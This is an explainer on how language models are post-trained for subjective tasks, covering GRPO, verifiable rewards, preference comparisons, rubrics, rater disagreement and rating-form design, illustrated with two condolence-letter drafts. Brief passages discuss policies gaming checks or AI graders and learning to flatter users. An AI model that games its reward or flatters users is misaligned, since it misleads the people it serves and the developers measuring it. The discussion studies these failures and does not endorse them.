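# Training Signals for Subjective Tasks: Preference Data, Rubrics and Who Controls Them

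## What a training signal is and what makes one verifiable

Developers first train a language model, a program that continues text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. This stage, pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge, and everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. A training signal is the information they use to compute each change to the model during post-training. For some tasks the signal is easy to obtain. For example, a program can compare the model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the right answer. A story, a letter or a piece of advice has no right answer to compare against, so the signal has to come from somebody's judgement of quality or from a stand-in for that judgement.

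Pretraining alone is not enough to make a model respond well to prompts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large pretrained model from Meta names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and dates of office, then stops.

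Developers usually begin post-training with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to questions. This teaches the form of an answer, but somebody has to supply the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers itself, and training raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the worse ones, so the model also learns what to avoid.

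### Sampling, scoring and updating

The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *reward* is the number a response receives, which training aims to raise. In each round, the developers sample several responses to a prompt from the policy. The responses differ because the model picks each token by a weighted random draw. A program, a person or another model gives each response a reward. An update rule then adjusts the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy and often reuses earlier prompts. Lambert reports that when the reward comes from a simple check, training may go over the same few data points hundreds or thousands of times.

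Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common update rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy writes four responses, which receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the results, which researchers call advantages, are roughly +1.6, 0, −0.4 and −1.2. The update makes the first response more likely, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less likely, especially the last. Further terms in the formula keep each update small and hold the policy close to its starting point. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses to each question, which gives a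 much steadier average than four.

The update depends only on reward differences within the group, so adding 0.05 to all four rewards doesn't change it. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) links this weakness to tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

The division can also magnify noise in the grading. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, nearly as large as in the first example, although a difference of 0.01 may be only noise. This can happen when a grader scores letters on a fine scale, but not when arithmetic problems get rewards of 1 or 0. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. In the usual set-up, every token in a response also gets the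 same advantage, so one clumsy sentence in a good letter becomes more likely along with the rest of it.

### From a sum to a letter of condolence

GRPO works the same way wherever the rewards come from. Lambert's example of an easy source of rewards is the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model works through the addition and puts its final answer inside an agreed marker. A short program extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. That number is a *verifiable reward*, meaning it comes from a check that does not depend on anyone's taste. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

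A verifiable reward requires a check that gives the same result even when run by people who disagree about everything else. It does not require a single right answer. Many programs compute the Fibonacci numbers correctly, and a few unit tests (trial runs with known results) can accept them all. Lambert recalls that his group first planned to name the method after "ground truth", but says "verifiable" fits better because of cases like this one.

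A check also covers only what it tests. The program that looks for 77 ignores the working, so a response that reaches 77 through faulty steps also scores 1. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, describes work that penalises such steps. Training on checks can also have side effects. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several, including that models follow instructions less faithfully and less often decline questions they shouldn't answer.

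Suppose the prompt is instead "write a 150-word letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died", and the policy produces two drafts. Draft A is warm and plain.

> Dear Ruth,
>
> I was very sorry to hear that your father has died. I have thought of you often since we heard.
>
> I never met him, but I know him a little from your stories, and it was always clear how much you loved him.
>
> Please don't worry about anything here. We will look after your work between us for as long as you need, and nobody expects an answer to emails, or to this letter.
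>
> If something practical would help, whether that is shopping, lifts to the station or someone to sit with, please ring me, at any hour. I will also call you next week, and you needn't pick up if you don't feel like talking.
>
> Everyone in the team sends their love. We will be glad to see you whenever you are ready, and not a day before.
>
> With warmest wishes,
> Tom

Draft B is longer and more ornate.

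> Dear Ruth,
>
> It is with the heaviest of hearts and the deepest sorrow that I take up my pen to offer you my most sincere condolences on the passing of your beloved father.
>
> Grief is the price we pay for love, and the depth of your sorrow today is the truest measure of the bond you shared. Though the lamp of his life has dimmed, its glow will light every path you walk, and his laughter will echo through the chambers of your memory for all the years to come.
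>
> A father is a lighthouse on the shore of our lives, steadfast in the storm and constant in the dark. Yours was surely such a man, and the world is a poorer and quieter place without him.
>
> In the difficult days ahead, may you find solace in the embrace of family, strength in the kindness of friends, and peace in the knowledge that those we love never truly leave us. Time, that gentle healer, will turn your tears into treasured remembrance.
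>
> Please know that my thoughts, and those of all your colleagues, are with you now and always.
>
> With profound and heartfelt sympathy,
> Tom

A word counter can show that A has 145 words and B has 194, including greeting and signature, so B is well over the length in the prompt. The count tells us very little about which letter Ruth would rather receive. Readers can disagree about that without either making a mistake that a program could catch. One may prefer A because it offers definite help, and find B hollow because it would suit any father. Another, from a family in which formal language is a mark of respect, may find A offhand and B right for the occasion.

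Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets its reward from judgements like these. People say which responses they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its prediction becomes the reward in the loop above. RLVR keeps the same loop and objective, as *Tulu 3* (2024) explains, but replaces the reward model with a verification function.

### The range between them

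Many requests fall between the sum and the letter. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert gives the example of a user who asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. A program can instantly check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the poem is any good. Eight dull, off-topic sentences would pass if each began with g. The condolence letter also has a checkable part, its length, though length matters less to the letter than the g rule does to the poem. Someone still has to choose a tolerance, since a strict reading of "150-word" would fail both A and B.

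An explanation of opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, falls further along. A grader can catch an outright error in the economics, but clarity and completeness are matters of degree. Creative writing and open conversation are at the far end. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes them as lacking explicit ground truth and judged on criteria such as coherence, creativity and utility. Many different responses can be good, and *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that each may satisfy only some aspects of the request, which a single pass or fail would hide.

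Developers can reward the parts of a task separately. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), programs check whatever has a definite answer or a strict format, and a model compares pairs of responses on qualities such as helpfulness and creativity. In the goldfish case, programs would check the rule about the letter g and the model would judge the poetry. The survey of grading methods also cites an experiment that used verifiable rewards for closed problems and judged rewards for open questions. The mixture beat either signal alone, but because the experiment combined different tasks, it only indirectly supports splitting the reward within a single task.

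Three signals are available for whatever remains after the checks. In a *comparison*, a person chooses the best of two or more responses to the same prompt. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the father's death directly" or "offers specific help", that a person or a model uses to grade each response. It is usually written for one prompt. A *model judgement* is a grade or choice made by a language model. It costs far less than a person's, but *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that it can change with the order and presentation of the responses. Developers often combine rubrics with model judgements. In the method described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted share of met criteria becomes the reward for an algorithm such as GRPO.

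All three signals are measurable proxies for the quality developers want. A comparison, for instance, only ranks two letters, and both may be poor. Lambert argues for collecting comparisons anyway, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Researchers were using that asymmetry before chatbots existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on goals that are hard to write as a formula. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, usually picking the better one within three to five seconds. They judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern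 for later chatbots in 2022. By Lambert's account, it used about 10,000 examples for imitation, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. OpenAI credited RLHF when it announced ChatGPT. The name RLVR came from Tülu 3 in late 2024, but the idea of rewarding correct answers is much older. Lambert counts OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to deploy it successfully, and says the whole industry soon prioritized this kind of training. The resulting reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF. Progress has been slower on subjective tasks. In February 2026, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* still described creative writing and brainstorming as an open challenge because nothing could verify the results.

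## Deciding how much of a task can be checked

A developer who wants to train a policy on a subjective task can divide the task into parts and ask four questions about each part.

1. Can a check give a verdict that doesn't depend on the policy's opinion or any other model's?
2. Does the check cover what matters about that part?
3. Is it cheap enough to run many thousands of times?
4. Does it still work once training rewards the policy for passing it?

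A part that gets four yeses can have a verifiable reward. Everything else needs a judgement of some kind.

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model on it. He gives a similar list of five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Some tasks are hard to verify only because checking is slow. Fact-checking every statement in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. Preparation sometimes makes checking faster, as an answer key does for a maths problem.

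The time each check takes matters because training requires so many checks. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of experiments in which the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 512 prompts in every round, or 8,192 responses to score. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 136 hours per round.

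Wei's list leaves out training pressure. A developer writes a check with certain responses in mind, but the check has to work on every response the policy can produce, and training favours any response that passes, whether or not it is good.

Length is the easiest part of the condolence letter to check. A word counter requires no judgment, uses almost no compute and gives a count that is hard to fake. But it measures only length, and the policy can reach 150 words by padding a thin letter or by cutting the offer of help from a good one. The name is nearly as easy to check, since a program can confirm that the greeting reads "Dear Ruth". This check is worth having because a wrong name would ruin the letter.

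A mention of the father's death is harder to check than it looks. A search for the word "died" passes draft A but fails draft B, which says "the passing of your beloved father". Adding "passing", "death" and "loss" to the search fixes that, but the search then also passes an insensitive letter that reads "Sorry about your father's passing, hope you can still make Thursday's deadline."

Tact can't be checked. "Nobody expects an answer to emails" is considerate in a letter to a grieving colleague and rude in a reply to a customer, so a list of phrases can't determine whether a letter is tactful. A model judge could grade tact cheaply, but the grade would be a model's opinion, and training would favor letters that score well with the judge, whether or not Ruth would like them.

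Wei expects models to become much better at checkable work than at other work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a gap of this kind in January 2026, in response to complaints at a developer meeting that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he admitted the failure and said OpenAI had chosen to put most of its effort into technical abilities. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reports that he also cited "limited bandwidth". The episode fits Wei's prediction but doesn't show the cause, because Altman was describing where OpenAI spent its effort and didn't say that training on coding and reasoning had itself damaged the writing.

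The complaint persists. In November 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had more work to do on making its newest models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's impression was that Astra 6.2 is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

### Many good answers

Requests with no single right answer are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 English prompts that people had sent to GPT-4. It labelled 26,070 as open-ended (allowing several valid answers) and 8,817 as closed. Creative writing makes up 58% of the open-ended set, called Infinity-Chat, and brainstorming makes up 15%, with some overlap between categories. The three-to-one ratio doesn't describe all chatbot use, because the researchers kept only single requests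 of 15 to 200 characters, which excludes most long documents and programs.

They then recruited 2,296 raters through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons, or 31,250 judgements in total. Preference datasets more often have about three raters per item, too few to tell an even split from a near-consensus with one dissenter. With 25 raters, it was clear that on some pairs the votes spread almost evenly from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. About 85% of the raters came from the United States, Britain or Canada, and all had English as their first language, so these splits arose within a fairly uniform group.

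Jiang and colleagues also scored the 750 rated responses with six reward models and four model judges, and compared the scores with the average human rating by rank correlation. A rank correlation is 1 when two scorers put the responses in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The table shows how the correlations changed as they narrowed the set to the responses that raters disputed most, using two of their six measures of disagreement. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings spread over the scale, and the other is the share of raters who did not give the most common rating.

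| Scorer and measure of disagreement | All 750 responses | 120 most disputed | 30 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models, entropy | 0.33 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Reward models, share outside the majority | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Model judges, entropy | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Model judges, share outside the majority | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The researchers conclude that model scores follow human ratings less well where raters disagree, under either measure of disagreement. The reward models' results support this on entropy but not on the majority measure, where the correlation rises slightly. Thirty responses is also a very small sample. The correlation fell again when the researchers kept only responses of similar quality, but that would happen to any imperfect scorer, since small differences are harder to rank than large ones. The result in the first column is firmer. Even across all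 the responses, the reward models' rankings were only weakly correlated with the human one, and individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46.

The responses themselves were much alike. The researchers drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts, using sampling settings that allowed plenty of variety, and measured how close in meaning the responses were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. Responses from different companies' models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river and sometimes to a weaver.

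The comparison with unrelated responses exaggerates the effect, since any two answers to one prompt share a subject. The researchers also did not measure how similar 50 people's metaphors would be. They don't know the cause, but suggest shared training data or training on other models' output. Because of this similarity, many of the comparisons a developer collects will be between two versions of the same idea. If every candidate uses a river metaphor, a reward model can't learn from the raters' choices that they would have preferred a different metaphor.

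### How disagreement limits prediction

When raters disagree, even a perfect model of their tastes will sometimes mispredict one person's choice. Suppose that on every comparison each rater independently picks the more popular option with probability *p*. Two raters agree if both pick it, which has probability *p*², or if both pick the other one, which has probability (1 − *p*)². If raters agree on 73% of comparisons, then

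*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.84. The best a reward model can do is to name the more popular option every time, and it will then match a single rater's label 84% of the time. More data won't raise that figure.

The 84% ceiling assumes that every comparison splits raters in the same proportion. Suppose raters are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%. Two raters still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but the best possible model is also right only 73% of the time, because it can only guess on the even splits. An agreement rate of 73% therefore puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%, and developers need several raters per comparison to find out where. This ceiling applies to predicting one person's label. A model can predict the majority vote of 25 raters more accurately, because individual quirks largely cancel out.

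*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song et al., 2025) tested seven reward models on subjective requests from LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. The reward models picked the same answer as the user 60% to 69% of the time, although the best of them scored 84% on a benchmark that puts more weight on correctness. Each LMArena comparison has only one user's verdict, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches are reward model errors and how many reflect ordinary disagreement among users.

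### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison only ranks responses, so the losing one may still be good. Jia and colleagues collected 10,794 LMArena comparisons on creative and everyday requests, and users had picked a winner in 78.8% of them. Two other people reread 50 of these cases and found both answers acceptable in over 92%. The sample is small, but it suggests that most losing answers were acceptable.

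The researchers also had GPT-4o list criteria that might explain a preference for each answer, then grouped the criteria by similarity to look for what distinguished the winners. Criteria that favoured winners and criteria that favoured losers did not form separate groups. Some users chose long, detailed answers and others chose short, direct ones.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked people which answers were acceptable instead of which was best. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three people saw each prompt, and each marked three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two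 answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. For example, the answers in position C were the most popular on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

The 79% is weak evidence that participants agreed on particular alternatives. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure mostly reflects how readily people accept more than one answer. A reward model doesn't have to discard the runner-up, since it scores every response and can give two good letters similar scores. Forced choices make that harder, because they record a winner even when a rater likes both equally. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the size of the loss in practice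 remains unknown.

### Pooled and personal preferences

Combining people's choices can produce a cycle of preferences that no score can express. Suppose three equal groups of raters read the plain letter A, the ornate letter B and a two-line note, C. One group ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the last C-A-B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

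A reward model gives each letter one score. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. If developers train the reward model on all three pairs equally, the best fit gives the letters the same score, even though every rater had a clear order of preference. A group of equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. A cycle like this needs fairly balanced groups, because if more than half the raters share one order, the majority choices follow it.

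*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from voting theory, to argue that any way of combining different preferences favours some people's values over others'. The theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as never producing a cycle and never letting one person dictate the result. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, because they learn continuous scores. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the pool produces a direct model. A user in the minority on directness, formality and level of detail gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

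Gârbacea wants models to learn individual preferences instead. A developer can put a user's past choices in the prompt, train a small set of parameters for each user, or split the reward into a shared part and a personal part. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on the LaMP benchmark, but also accepts that they could trap people in their existing views or manipulate them, and proposes keeping the same safety rules for everyone.

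Results from Jia and colleagues suggest that a reward model can follow a personal preference once someone states it. They trained small reward models to read a list of criteria along with two answers, and the models picked the answer that fit the criteria about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading both answers, to explain why one might win, so the criteria gave strong hints. Finding out what a user wants is harder. In the condolence letter example, Tom is the user but Ruth has to read the letter, and a system that has learned Tom's taste may have learned nothing about hers.

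### Judgements formed on the spot

Personalising a model makes sense only if people have stable preferences for it to learn. Drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that raters' answers often don't reflect stable preferences. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same questions months apart, their earlier and later answers on several political issues were only weakly related. Many had no opinion and answered anyway. Later studies found that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

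Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four kinds. Some come from raters who have no view and answer only because the task requires it. Some reflect a view formed on the spot, which holds some information but shifts with wording and context. Some reflect a fault in the task or a rater's misreading of it. The rest reflect a real preference, which should stay much the same when the question is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should leave out answers from raters with no view instead of averaging them with the others. Repeating questions won't catch every problem, because one rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting".

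They tested this on PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times. A PluriHarms rater gave a request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and gave much the same request in different words a 0.

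The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful. On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 apart. In the PRISM breakdown, the researchers judged that 57% of the inconsistent scores for identical replies came from people with no real view. That is 25 of 44 cases they had selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't apply to preference data as a whole.

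Less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that inconsistency is random and averages out over many raters. It shows that the choice of raters changes the result, but not that the new verdicts are better. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who scores near the top of a scale has less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters improves a reward model. Background and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen people in advance.

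Most of this evidence concerns scores for harm and for whole replies. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences between two concrete responses when one is clearly better. The two condolence letters are a harder case, because a rater who has never thought about whether a father is like a lighthouse will form a view while reading draft B, and might form a different one the week after a funeral.

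### Turning open tasks into multiple choice

Zhang and colleagues tried to give open tasks a verifiable reward by changing the task. They turned about 20,000 existing comparisons into questions. The policy sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and picks the one it judges better. A program returns 1 if its choice matches the preference data and 0 otherwise. For the condolence letter, the policy would read both drafts and answer "A" or "B".

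The check takes little compute, and a two-way choice gives the policy little room to game it. But the answer key is somebody's preference, so the reward still depends on taste, and the key carries over all the disagreement and instability in the original data. The check also tests only whether the policy can choose between letters, not whether it can write one. When the researchers trained only on these questions, the policy's responses shrank and stayed short. To counter this, they added ordinary RLHF on a small set of prompts, with a tenth of the weight, which brought back the reward model they had hoped to do without.

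The mixture helped models that reason at length before they answer. On seven benchmarks, the average score of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was 32.7 before training, 37.5 after RLHF alone and 40.8 after the mixture. Nearly half of the mixture's lead over RLHF came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, and the average combines scores on different scales. Training the model on the same comparisons with a more direct method, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, produced an average of only 33.8, so the multiple-choice format seems to have made better use of the data. For a model without a built-in reasoning stage, the mixture's lead over RLHF was 0.5 points, and RLHF alone did slightly better on one of the two creative-writing benchmarks.

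## Designing the question put to raters

Raters compare responses using an on-screen form, which determines what they see, which answers they can give, and how much of each answer reaches the reward model. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the form they had used to collect comparisons for an early assistant, and later data collection efforts still borrow from both.

### Two forms from 2022

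*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected judgements for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. For each prompt, a contractor scored every response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the responses, between four and nine of them, from best to worst. The form encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

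The written instructions asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume facts that the prompt leaves out. For borderline cases, contractors had to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Contractors put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same two responses could have been ranked differently at the two stages.

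Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors. These models predicted the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors in the training set, so they had learned more than the habits of a few individuals.

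For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected comparisons through a chat window. The rater typed a request, saw two responses, and pressed one of eight buttons, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The chosen response became part of the conversation, and the rater typed the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The basic instruction was to choose the more helpful and honest response, and the researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant. On about 320 comparisons, raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, though the researchers suspected the sample was poor.

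### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

A rating gives each response its own score, so it shows when both responses are bad, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A comparison avoids that problem because the same person judges both responses at once.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) tested ratings and comparisons side by side in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which response they preferred and by how much. Their preferences correlated closely with the gaps in helpfulness scores (0.90). When the helpfulness scores were equal, raters still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences.

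Part of that 45.5% may come from the method. The form had no option for a tie, and the researchers kept only the three most similar answers from the three to five raters on each pair. If five raters thought two letters equally good and chose at random between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", at least three would always give the same answer.

Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. A model trained on ratings first and comparisons second reached 93.7. Comparisons derived from the ratings had worked less well in early experiments, so a developer who wants both kinds of data should ask raters for comparisons as well as ratings.

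Asking raters to rank several responses produces more comparisons per reading. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. But those 36 pairs all reflect one person's judgment on one occasion. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled such pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones) after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

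### Scales and ties

Lambert describes two common scales. The five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and the eight-point scale has four strengths of preference for each response and no tie. A tie option spares raters who like both responses equally from having to pick one, but it also lets raters avoid close reading by calling everything a tie. Nvidia's researchers left ties out for that reason.

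Ties tend to occur even when raters have no tie option. Anthropic's detailed instructions told raters to press a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, and the researchers then discarded every comparison with the weakest preference. In the HelpSteer2 data, 22% of pairs averaged out to zero because raters preferred different responses, and the researchers dropped those pairs too.

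*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's next collection, which uses a six-step scale with no tie and an extra option for when neither response is valid. Under its guidelines, raters who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. This makes the answers more consistent, but "A slightly better" can mean that the rater liked A more or only that A was shorter. The reward model receives the same label in both cases.

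Recording how strongly raters prefer one response over another can improve a reward model. In the 2024 experiments, a reward model that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for one that ignored strength. Requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores for stronger preferences brought no gain. Anthropic used strength only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

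### Separate verdicts, reasons and edits

Asking for a single overall verdict lets raters weigh accuracy against tone as they would in life, but each rater decides how much each one counts. Anthropic collected preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the two often conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, while a model trained on both handled both. Collecting the data separately also lets developers choose how much of each to use in training.

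HelpSteer3's raters score responses on five qualities, then compare the responses using a fixed order of priorities. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, while length and complexity only break ties. To show how to weigh errors, the guidelines use the example of a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Raters should prefer a response that names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong over one that names the wrong winner but gets the rest right.

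Separate questions help only if raters can answer them. OpenAI at first asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", which required them to guess how somebody might use the text. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content.

Written reasons are less useful for training than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out the raters' reasons before naming the better response, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 pairs and the reasons were free-form, so a larger or more structured set might give a different result. Reasons still help find faults in a rating form, because they show what raters were looking at.

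Edits give more detailed feedback than a choice between two responses. Late in its project, Anthropic let some raters rewrite one of the responses, then recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. If a rater changes one sentence, the two versions differ only in that sentence, so the reward model is trained on a preference about that specific change. However, edits take time, and they affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

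### Conversations and the people who start them

Responses to a single prompt are simple to judge, but they don't show how a model handles a follow-up such as "make it shorter, and mention that he was a teacher". Anthropic's raters could test this because they chatted with the model live. HelpSteer3 instead gives raters a finished conversation and asks them to judge only the last reply. Its researchers had replaced the assistant's earlier replies with text from other models, which made some conversations read oddly, though a check of about a hundred suggested this was rare.

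Live chat also means that the person who wrote the request judges the answers. Tom knows whether he ever met Ruth's father, which a stranger would have to guess. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' requests, and Ouyang and colleagues accept that the contractors may have misread what some customers wanted. But people like responses that flatter them, so Tom may prefer the letter that makes him sound eloquent. Lambert lists as an open question whether prompt writers should judge the answers at all, given the risk of teaching models to please them. If somebody else judges, live conversation becomes impractical.

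### Why the responses should come from the policy

*On-policy data* is preference data collected on responses from the policy or a closely related model. Suppose the policy already writes competent letters like drafts A and B, but the comparisons come from two much weaker models, one that gets Ruth's name wrong and one that stops halfway. The reward model learns to reward correct names and finished letters. The policy's drafts always have both, so they all get nearly the same score, and GRPO magnifies the remaining noise.

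Training also moves the policy towards kinds of response that no rater has seen, and the reward model can misjudge them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a reward model compared two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other gave a fluent explanation with false numbers. The reward model strongly preferred the false one. The researchers suggest this may be because they wrote both answers themselves, while the reward model had trained only on text from models.

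To address this, Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week for five weeks and had raters evaluate each new policy. This added 22,000 comparisons, and raters preferred the resulting models. The raters probably improved over the same period, which complicates the result, but Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with a fixed amount of data to support it.

Preference data from other models can be useful. HelpSteer3's responses came from 17 models, none of them from Meta's Llama family, and Nvidia used the resulting reward models to train a Llama model. Responses from two different models also tend to differ more than two drafts from one policy, so they are easier to judge. Lambert cites research that favours on-policy data over pooled responses, but says the need for on-policy data is "not well documented".

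### Who should judge

Crowd workers can say which of two letters reads better to an ordinary person, but they are weaker on anything that needs checking. Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with broken web links, although the company's detailed instructions included a warning that the assistant makes up websites.

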